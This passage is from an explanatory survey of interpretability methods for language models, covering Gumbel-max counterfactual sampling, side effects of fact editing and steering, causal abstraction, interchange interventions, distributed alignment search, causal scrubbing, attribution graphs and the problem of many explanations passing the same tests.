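In the colour example, the ratios are 1.2 for "blue", 1 for "green" and 0.5 for "red". Under stability, an observed "blue" would have stayed "blue", while an observed "green" could have become "blue" but not "red". Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel-max always satisfies stability. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption we used to settle the two-coin example.

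A sampler that lists the outcomes in a fixed order can violate counterfactual stability. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one happens. A change then makes the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With the outcomes listed in that order, the same random draw now gives the third outcome, even though the third has become less likely and the second has not. If the last two outcomes swap places in the list, the draw gives the fourth instead.

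Chatzi and colleagues compared a Gumbel-max sampler with a fixed-order sampler on Llama 3 8B-Instruct. They changed single tokens in the model's replies to 2,000 questions and regenerated the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise, and closer with Gumbel-max than with the fixed-order sampler. They also point out that stability is no longer guaranteed if the program samples only from the most likely tokens, which is a common practice.

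Other noise models besides Gumbel-max also have the stability property, and they can give different answers. Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose choosing from a family of mechanisms by a measurable criterion, such as how little the estimated effects vary. Stability is also not always the right assumption. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) gives an example in which we know that a treatment makes no patient worse off, which rules out a bad outcome that stability permits.

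Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel-max sampling with a theorem. If a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to the log-probabilities of three or more tokens and picks the highest score, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this kind of model for human choices in 1927, and Ravfogel and colleagues say they rely on it by appeal to precedent. Precedent is a weak reason to apply the model to a computer program, because the sampler's code can be checked. If the original run used a fixed-order sampler, the Gumbel-max answer applies to a different system from the one that produced the output.

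Operators can avoid this problem by using Gumbel-max from the start and saving the noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this for a language-model agent and replays the saved noise under a different prompt. The method still has to estimate the noise in the agent's environment from what happened.

### Side effects of edits and steering

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to check whether common interventions change only what they are supposed to change. They tested:

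- MEMIT, which edits facts by changing MLP weights, on GPT2-XL. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Gender steering, which shifts activations from those typical of men's biographies towards those typical of women's, on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B.
- Steering towards honesty, on Llama 3 8B.
- Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions, also on Llama 3 8B.

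For each intervention, the original model continued 500 prompts by up to 25 tokens. Each prompt was the first five words of a randomly chosen Wikipedia sentence, so few concerned the Louvre, koalas or gender. Ravfogel and colleagues then inferred the noise behind each continuation and reused it to regenerate the text with the altered model. An intervention that had no effect on a passage would therefore leave it word for word the same, whereas with fresh noise even an unaltered model would have written something different.

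The MEMIT edits were the most precise, but the regenerated texts still differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance, a measure of how much one would have to retype to turn one text into the other. These pairs show some of the unintended changes:

| Intervention | Original text | Text with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Koala edit | A species is native to Mexico and Central America | It is native to Switzerland and northern Italy |
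| Gender steering (GPT2-XL) | An assistant professor works in education | He works in microbiology and immunology |
| Honesty steering | A song was on the album "Doo-Wops and Hooligans" | It was on the album "Duality" |
| Instruction tuning | An Egyptian athlete is a weightlifter | He is a squash player |

The first difference in each pair must come from the intervention, because the noise and the preceding text are the same. Later differences may result only from the first, since the model is then continuing a different text. Edit distance therefore depends a lot on how early the first difference occurs. A researcher could also detect these side effects without counterfactuals, by comparing the two models' token probabilities on the same text. The pairs are useful mainly because they show how a shift in probabilities changes the writing.

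Ravfogel and colleagues also regenerated 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one text, the Louvre's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. The 45.4% is a poor estimate of how often the edit fails, because three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris", which regeneration could not remove. The inferred noise also makes words from the original text, including "Paris", more likely to reappear.

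### The same token with a different meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that fixed noise preserves tokens rather than their meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. Fixed noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, so its cautious choice with the bear makes a reckless choice with the lion more likely.

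Their alternative is to sort actions into classes, such as cautious and courageous, and carry over information about the class instead of the token. Someone has to choose the classes, and different choices can give different counterfactuals.

A related problem arises in ordinary prose because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If the new text has one extra word near the start, all the later noise applies to different words.

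### Treating the model as truly random

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that a general account of counterfactuals should leave out the sampling noise. A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic program, which may start from something like the current time. If we model that program literally, the answer to "What would the model have written if the prompt had been different?" could change when we add "and it had been Wednesday", though hardly anyone asking the original question cares about the day. Gumbel-max removes such details by substituting a different sampler, but its answers then depend on which sampler is substituted.

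Beckers treats each token as truly random, with no hidden number that determines it. In this *nondeterministic causal model*, a run reveals only that certain causes had a certain effect on one occasion. A variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them changes, the variable's ordinary probabilities apply. Every output token depends on the whole prompt, so a different prompt changes the causes of every token, and the original output provides no information about the new one. Beckers proves that

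P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

where x and y are the original prompt and output, x\* is the new prompt and y\* is a possible new output. The left side is the counterfactual probability, and the right side is the ordinary probability of getting y\* from x\*. To find out what the model might have written, one simply runs the new prompt. In the colour example, the answer is 0.6 whatever the original colour was.

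For changes to the prompt, all three levels of the causal hierarchy then give the same numbers. Observing a prompt and setting it were already equivalent. The levels still differ in meaning, because the ordinary probability describes what happens when someone enters x\*, while the counterfactual probability describes what might have happened, on an occasion when someone entered x, had they entered x\* instead. We can compute both the same way, but this is a discovery about language models and does not hold for random processes in which each step depends only on the one before.

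The theorem covers changes to prompts but not to activations. Beckers leaves changes to the model's parameters for future work, so the result does not yet apply to patching, steering or editing.

This account also has an odd consequence when the input has no influence on the output's probabilities. In one of Beckers's examples, the output is a number from 1 to 1,000, and every number is equally likely whatever the input. If the output was 1, then on this account a different input would have led to another number with probability 0.999. With the Gumbel noise held fixed, the output would have stayed 1.

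For tasks where closeness to the original matters, Beckers suggests excluding the outcomes that would violate stability and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This avoids choosing a noise model, but the counterfactual probabilities no longer average to the experimental result. In the colour example, the probability of "blue" after the change becomes 1 if the original answer was "blue", 0.67 if it was "green" and 0.6 if it was "red". The weighted average is 0.82, but running the new prompt gives "blue" only 60% of the time. Pona and colleagues hold that any counterfactual method must match the experimental average, as Gumbel-max and fresh draws both do.

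### Which method suits which purpose

Fixed noise is useful for comparing individual texts when random variation would otherwise hide an effect. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, and the median income was the same for men and women. When they changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The share of people whose income would have fallen depends on the noise model, but the average change in income does not, since fresh draws would give the same average over enough runs.

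Fixed noise also helps to produce a new text that resembles an old one. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses it to write improved versions of students' work that stay close to the originals, with an adjustable setting for how much the noise counts. Because the students wrote the originals themselves, the inferred noise does not correspond to any sampling that actually happened.

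Fresh draws are better for finding out how a model generally behaves under another prompt, such as how often it would refuse. They require no access to the sampler, so outsiders can use them on commercial models. Beckers also recommends them for explaining an output by finding a small change to the prompt that has a large effect, because a bias towards the original output makes such changes harder to find.

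Someone investigating an incident may want to know whether a model would have refused a particular request if one sentence had been missing from the prompt. If the operator saved the random numbers and knows the sampler, replaying the run without that sentence gives a definite answer. Otherwise, the investigator can report the probability of refusal with and without the sentence, which requires no assumption about those numbers.

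## Claims about concepts and algorithms, which need a second causal model

The claim "The model added the first two numbers, then the third" refers to a running total, but the network's equations contain no variable for that total. To test the claim, a researcher needs a second causal model that contains the total, and a map that specifies which activations stand for it.

Three small networks show why patching alone is not enough. Each takes three numbers a, b and c, computes two activations h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, and outputs y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>, which always equals a + b + c. The table shows the result of copying h<sub>1</sub> from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on another input.

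| h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Patched output on (1, 2, 3) | Patched output on (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | c | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | b | 12 | 13 |
| a | b + c | 9 | 12 |

The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 9, so the patch changes the output in every case. This shows that h<sub>1</sub> affects the output in all three networks, but not which of them adds the first two numbers first. To determine that, we have to know what output the claim predicts.

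We can write the claim as an algorithm that computes one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c. S is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing S with 9 in the first run gives 9 + 3 = 12, so a network that works this way should also output 12 when the researcher patches the activation that stands for S from the second run into the first. The network in the first row passes this test and the one in the last row fails.

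The middle network also passes, although it adds a and c first. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so taking any two numbers from the second input raises the total by 6. The inputs in the last column, which come from a worked example by the Stanford AI Lab, avoid this coincidence. For those inputs, the algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14, and only the first network outputs 14.

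### Causal abstraction

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher has to state an *alignment* between them. As Geiger and colleagues define it, an alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations and maps the values of those activations to values of the variable. Some activations may be left unassigned.

The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, under a given alignment, if the two respond alike to every matched pair of interventions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes this as two routes to the same result. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. In symbols, for every intervention i that has a translation,

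τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

Researchers usually don't know in advance which activations mean S = 9. Geiger and colleagues translate activations into values of S by running the model and the algorithm on the same inputs. When the algorithm has S = 9 on an input, they take the values of the chosen activations on that input to mean S = 9. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of S, no translation exists and the alignment fails. Activations that no input produces have no translation either, so the test uses only values from real runs.

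One of their own examples shows how demanding the definition is. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers:

- h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)
- h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>)
- h<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>
- y = (h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + h<sub>3</sub>) / 2

Geiger and colleagues ignore h<sub>3</sub>, merge h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> into one variable, and reduce that variable to a yes-or-no value for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting algorithm outputs the first number if so and the second if not. They present it as a causal abstraction of the network, but it does not meet their definition of one.

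If we run the network on (5, 3) but replace h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> with their values from a run on (3, 7), the answer to the question changes from yes to no, so the algorithm outputs the second number, 3. The network outputs (0 + 4 + 8) / 2 = 6, which is neither number. A probe could read from h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> which number is larger, and patching them changes the output, but the network uses them only for the size of the gap between the numbers. An algorithm that adds the gap to the sum and halves the result predicts 6 correctly.

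### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

The swaps in these examples are *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs the algorithm on a base input but gives one variable the value it takes on a second input, then runs the network on the same base input but gives the matching activations the values they take on the second input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these tests in which the two outputs agree. On the two tests in the first table, the three adding networks score 100%, 50% and 0%, even though all of them add perfectly. If the second input is always the same as the base input, the swap changes nothing and the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy.

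Geiger and colleagues also work through a case that passes every test. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. On the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". On (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. Replacing the first pair's result in the first run with this one gives two non-matches, so the answer should become "true".

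A network built by hand to work this way agrees with the algorithm on every possible swap. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to choose a base and a second input, or 531,441 if each pair's result comes from a separate input. No one could run every swap on a language model, so a published accuracy is an estimate from a sample of swaps.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable in a trained network may share all of its neurons with other variables. Suppose the adding network stores its values as h<sub>1</sub> = S + c and h<sub>2</sub> = S − c, and outputs h<sub>1</sub>. The activations are 6 and 0 on (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 on (4, 5, 6). According to the algorithm, replacing S in the first run with its value from the second should give 12, but replacing h<sub>1</sub> gives 15 and replacing h<sub>2</sub> leaves the output at 6.

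The two neurons together still encode the total. Their sum is 2S and their difference is 2c. If we take the sum from the second run (18) and keep the difference from the first (6), h<sub>1</sub> becomes (18 + 6) / 2 = 12, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows:

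1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a location in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activations at that location.
3. Run the network on a base input and a second input, and rotate both activations.
4. Replace k of the base run's rotated coordinates with those from the second run.
5. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to make them agree more often.
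7. Repeat with many pairs, then measure accuracy on pairs that played no part in training.

The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. Only the rotation changes.

Geiger and colleagues report that looking at the weights of a network trained on the shape task reveals nothing about the algorithm, but that the method found a rotation under which the pair-by-pair algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

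Training for agreement can also find a direction that produces the predicted outputs through a route the network does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed in GPT-2. Testing on new pairs guards against memorising the training pairs, but it does not rule out a dormant route, which would work on the new pairs too.

### What a middling score can hide

An accuracy of 78% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li and colleagues developed a way to tell these apart. They link two inputs if swapping the variable works in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

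They tested this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true or false. The search found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 78%. The swaps worked mostly on inputs where "p and q" is false, and on those inputs the final answer is r. The location therefore held r rather than the final answer. Repeating the analysis recovered the rest of the algorithm and ruled out "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answers as the original formula.

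Another test used prompts that list ten people, each filling a container with a drink, and then ask about one of them. The proposed variable was that person's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct were linked. The variable worked for people near the beginning or at the very end of the list but failed for those in the middle.

In a third test, on Llama-3.1-8B, the variable was the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. The 98% is weak evidence, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a patch that did nothing would also pass. Only swaps between groups could have shown that the model has a language variable, and these mostly failed. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the directions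 separate a few major languages but don't capture language as a whole.

### Results from the benchmark and the shared task

The *MIB* benchmark compares methods for locating variables by testing them on the same tasks. Mueller and colleagues proposed an algorithm for each task and chose the input pairs carefully, because random pairs can leave out important cases.

For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has the letters A to D with the right answer in fourth place, and the second question has different letters with the right answer in second place. Copying the position from the second question into the base question should produce "B", the letter in second place in the base question. Copying the answer letter instead should produce a letter from the second question. A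 single pair of questions can therefore distinguish two variables that usually vary together.

The addition algorithm carries a one when the last digits add up to ten or more, so it carries a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the zero carry from the second should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

The table shows accuracies for four ways of choosing what to swap. The first number in each cell is an average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer. The addition results are for Llama-3.1 8B and the others for Gemma-2 2B.

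| What the patch swaps | Position of the answer | Answer letter | A city's country | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 79% (96%) | 95% (100%) | 57% (67%) | 52% (66%) |
| Selected neurons | 56% (76%) | 89% (100%) | 50% (64%) | 52% (64%) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 48% (57%) | 76% (89%) | 48% (56%) | 41% (60%) |
| The whole activation | 43% (69%) | 62% (100%) | 49% (57%) | 35% (46%) |

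Distributed alignment search did best overall, which is expected because it is the only method that uses the algorithm's predictions to find its directions. More surprisingly, sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations from few features did not produce units that match the variables in these algorithms.

Swapping the whole activation in the best layer scores 100% for the answer letter because the activation there already contains the answer, so the score doesn't show how the model found it. In the tests of a city's country, half the prompts ask about something else, such as the continent, and the patch should leave the answer unchanged. A patch with no effect would pass those tests and score about 50% overall, so an average of 57% is a weak result. The benchmark's tests of a city's language are balanced the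 same way, so distributed alignment search's 60% on Llama-3.1 8B is not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' 14.3% for the same model.

The carried one was the clearest failure. Mueller and colleagues report results no better than chance for Gemma and only faint signs of success for Llama. Llama treats a multi-digit number as a single token while Gemma splits it into digits, which may explain the difference. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the carry in a way that no set of directions can isolate, and a low score cannot show which is true.

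Teams at a 2025 workshop on interpreting language models competed to improve on these scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Only one team entered the competition to locate variables. It submitted two extensions of distributed alignment search that add nonlinear functions during training. One uses a small neural network and the other only a function that squashes large values.

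On facts about cities in Llama, both extensions clearly beat the original. The simpler extension raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. On the carried 1 in arithmetic, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for the original.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find variables that the model does not have, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. In that case, many algorithms could pass the same tests. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, so the gains may not have depended on the extra flexibility. The organisers still want further controls before anyone concludes that the model itself has these variables.

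### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the output changes as an algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when an explanation implies it should. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022).

The researcher first states which parts of the network compute which quantities, and treats everything else as irrelevant. For each input, the researcher then replaces every relevant activation with its value on a random input for which the quantity it supposedly computes has the same value, and replaces irrelevant activations with values from unrelated inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

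Suppose we explain a network that adds a, b and c by saying that h<sub>1</sub> carries a + b and h<sub>2</sub> carries c. To test this on the input (1, 2, 3), we can replace h<sub>1</sub> with its value from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3, and h<sub>2</sub> with its value from (5, 5, 3), where c is also 3. If the explanation is right, the network still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. If h<sub>1</sub> instead carries a + c and h<sub>2</sub> carries b, the output is 8 + 5 = 13. If h<sub>1</sub> carries a and h<sub>2</sub> carries b + c, the output is 0 + 8 = 8.

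Replacing everything at once is important. In a network where h<sub>1</sub> = a + b, h<sub>2</sub> = a + b + c and the output is h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>1</sub> contains the running total, but nothing uses it. If we scrubbed only h<sub>1</sub>, the output would never change and the false explanation would pass. Scrubbing h<sub>2</sub> as well shows that the explanation is false, since h<sub>2</sub> on (5, 5, 3) is 13. A single interchange intervention on h<sub>1</sub> also shows this, because the algorithm predicts 12 and the network still outputs 6.

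Scrubbing cannot test an explanation that treats no two inputs as equivalent, because such an explanation allows no replacements and so passes automatically. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation permits many replacements.

According to Asiaee, causal scrubbing can count as either testing a simplified model or measuring the effect of components, depending on which score a researcher reports. That may be why Joshi and colleagues could not decide which level to assign it.

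### Attribution graphs

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing require a person to think of the explanation first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for learning most of the second model from the network itself.

The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates what the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) compute, using a small number of active features at a time. Each feature reads from the model's running vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* whose parts are easier to interpret. The replacement model is only a rough copy, and the largest one for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

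To explain one output, the researchers therefore build a version for a single prompt. It differs from the general replacement model in two ways:

- It holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, along with the numbers by which the model divides its activations to normalise them.
- At every layer and token position, it adds an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder's features fail to reproduce.

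With these changes, the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because attention and normalisation no longer vary, each feature's direct contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions from the prompt, through the features, to the output. The researchers prune the weakest parts and group similar features by hand.

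The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. If an MLP's true output is 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. If a change to the prompt then lowers the true output to 4 and the features supply 5, the old error term would bring the total to 8 instead of 4. The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attended where they did or where the error terms come from. A later Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), extends the method to attention patterns.

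Testing a graph properly requires intervening on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital. It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features from another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

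That experiment resembles an interchange intervention with "the state" as the variable, except that the graph suggested the variable and where to find it, so nobody had to guess them.

The same paper's analysis of addition shows why this can help. For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer and the other computes its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. The *MIB* benchmark does not include Haiku, but Haiku's method shows how a network could add correctly without the variable that the benchmark tested for.

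Learned models have their own limits. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so showing that the model generally finds capitals this way requires tests on other prompts.

### Are interchange interventions counterfactual evidence?

Geiger and colleagues say of the shape example that the network and algorithm have "the same counterfactual behavior". Joshi and colleagues classify these tests as interventional. They object that the tests measure "a distributional invariance across input pairs", with no justification for which exogenous quantities stay fixed in an individual case.

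As with patching, the objection applies to the average score but not to a single test, in which the base input stays fixed. If patching h<sub>1</sub> on (1, 2, 3) gives 12, the network would have output 12 on that input if h<sub>1</sub> had taken the patched value.

The step from the activation to the concept remains uncertain. In the network where h<sub>1</sub> = a + c, the same patch also gives 12. The statement about h<sub>1</sub> is also true there, but "the network would have output 12 had its total for the first two numbers been 9" is false, because that network never computes such a total. So the test gives counterfactual evidence about activations, but it gives such evidence about a concept only if the alignment is correct, and one passed test is weak evidence that it is.

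### No second model, a proposed one or a learned one

The table groups the main methods by whether they use a second model and where it comes from.

| Method | Second model | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | None | A classifier can read the property from the activations |
| Patching, ablation and steering | None | Changing these activations changes the output on the inputs tested |
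| Interchange interventions | An algorithm the researcher proposes | Swapping the matched activations has the effect the algorithm predicts |
| Distributed alignment search | A proposed algorithm, with a learned map | Some directions exist for which such swaps work |
| Causal scrubbing | An explanation the researcher proposes | Performance survives the replacements that the explanation permits |
| Sparse autoencoder | A learned dictionary, with no equations linking features | A few features at a time can reconstruct the activations |
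| Attribution graph | A learned replacement network, adjusted to one prompt | These features contributed to this output by these routes, where interventions on the original agree |

Asiaee distinguishes claims that a simpler object preserves a model's causal behaviour from claims that certain components affect that behaviour. Researchers make both kinds of claim about circuits. Patching or ablating 26 attention heads is enough to show that they matter to a task. But a researcher who claims that the same heads form a smaller network that can stand in for the model is proposing a second causal model. The researcher must then show that the smaller network gives the same answers as the full model on ordinary prompts and responds as the full model does to changes in its internal activations.

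## How many explanations pass the same tests

A researcher who knows a network's equations can answer every counterfactual question about its activations, but may still not know which algorithm the network runs, because several algorithms can pass the same tests. On a third view, this lack of uniqueness is the main obstacle to claims about concepts and algorithms. A researcher could have complete evidence at all three levels and still be left with thousands of explanations.

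### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

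For the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons in the network that matched the intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

Uniqueness therefore failed in four ways:

- several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly;
- a single circuit had several consistent readings;
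- more than one algorithm matched the network perfectly;
- a single algorithm matched it in several places.

One circuit can have two readings. An example is a small network with inputs a and b, where h<sub>1</sub> = a + b, h<sub>2</sub> = 2 − a − b, and the output y is the smaller of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>.

| Inputs | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
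| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two readings of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> correctly describe every ordinary run. In the first, 1 and 2 both count as "true", so h<sub>1</sub> means "at least one input is 1", h<sub>2</sub> means "at least one input is 0", and the output is 1 when both are true. In the second, only 2 counts as "true", so h<sub>1</sub> means "both inputs are 1", h<sub>2</sub> means "both inputs are 0", and the output is 1 when neither is true.

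Here an intervention can distinguish between the two readings. Suppose we run the network with one input set to 0 and the other to 1, but give h<sub>1</sub> the value 0 from the run where both inputs are 0. On the second reading, the output should stay at 1, because "both inputs are 1" is false in both runs. The network outputs 0, as the first reading predicts. But the 159 matches had already passed tests of this kind with a perfect score.

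Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one reading in the circuit search. The circuit counts are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the larger circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

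They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Attaching any one of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

Some of the explanations in these counts hardly conflict. If a first-layer neuron carries "at least one input is 1" and a second-layer neuron copies it, the same variable has two locations, and Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as incompatible explanations. The search also found different algorithms for the same network, which is a more serious conflict.

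Researchers have also published rival explanations without setting out to find them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two studies of the same model, from 2023 and 2024, that gave seemingly valid but mutually inconsistent accounts of how it solved an algorithmic task.

### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search matches activations to an algorithm's variables with a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions, at least for interventions that use values from real inputs:

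1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for finite texts.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition may look demanding, but they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it if we ignore rounding.

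A hypothetical network that adds three numbers by looking up the answer illustrates why the theorem holds. It gives each input an ID number and stores an answer for each ID. The input (1, 2, 3) has ID 17 and answer 6, and (4, 5, 6) has ID 42 and answer 15. One layer has two neurons, one holding the ID and the other holding zero.

Suppose we want to show that this network starts by adding the first two numbers, although it doesn't. Our map rewrites the activation (17, 0) as (3, 17), where 3 is the running total for that input, and rewrites (42, 0) as (9, 42). Copying the running total from the second run into the first gives (9, 17). No input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose an activation that the later layers turn into 12. If we do this for every pair of inputs, the network passes every test.

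A different map would seem to show that the network adds the first and third numbers first. In both cases the map does the addition, and the network only needs to be able to output 12.

The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used the task of deciding whether two pairs of items both match or both differ, with random vectors in place of shapes. On a trained network, rotations matched the pair-by-pair algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest that the network compares the pairs early on. With a non-linear map, a reversible neural network, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the comparison happens.

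The non-linear map also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights, in a task with only two possible answers.

For language models, the task was to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. Among the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But non-linear maps reached 100% on models of every size with random weights.

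A researcher could have caught those cases by checking the models' ordinary answers, since a model that cannot do the task is not running an algorithm that solves it. But this check does not help in the case the theorem covers, where the network gives the right answers by some other method.

### When the map must be linear

A linear map cannot store a separate entry for every input, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the tests can fail. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps approached a perfect score only towards the end of training, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but cannot say exactly why it should favour linear maps. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too did part of the task.

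*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, shows that linearity is not enough. It proves that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. The main condition is that the first direction separates the inputs clearly enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

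Their example is an absurd rule of grammar, "The man is" but "The woman are". Suppose that a model stores gender in h<sub>1</sub>, as −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and never uses it to choose the verb. It stores number in h<sub>2</sub>, as −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and uses that. Let the map keep h<sub>1</sub> and replace h<sub>2</sub> with h<sub>2</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>:

- "The man" has h<sub>1</sub> = −1 and h<sub>2</sub> = −1, which the map rewrites as (−1, 0).
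- "The woman" has h<sub>1</sub> = 1 and h<sub>2</sub> = −1, which the map rewrites as (1, −2).

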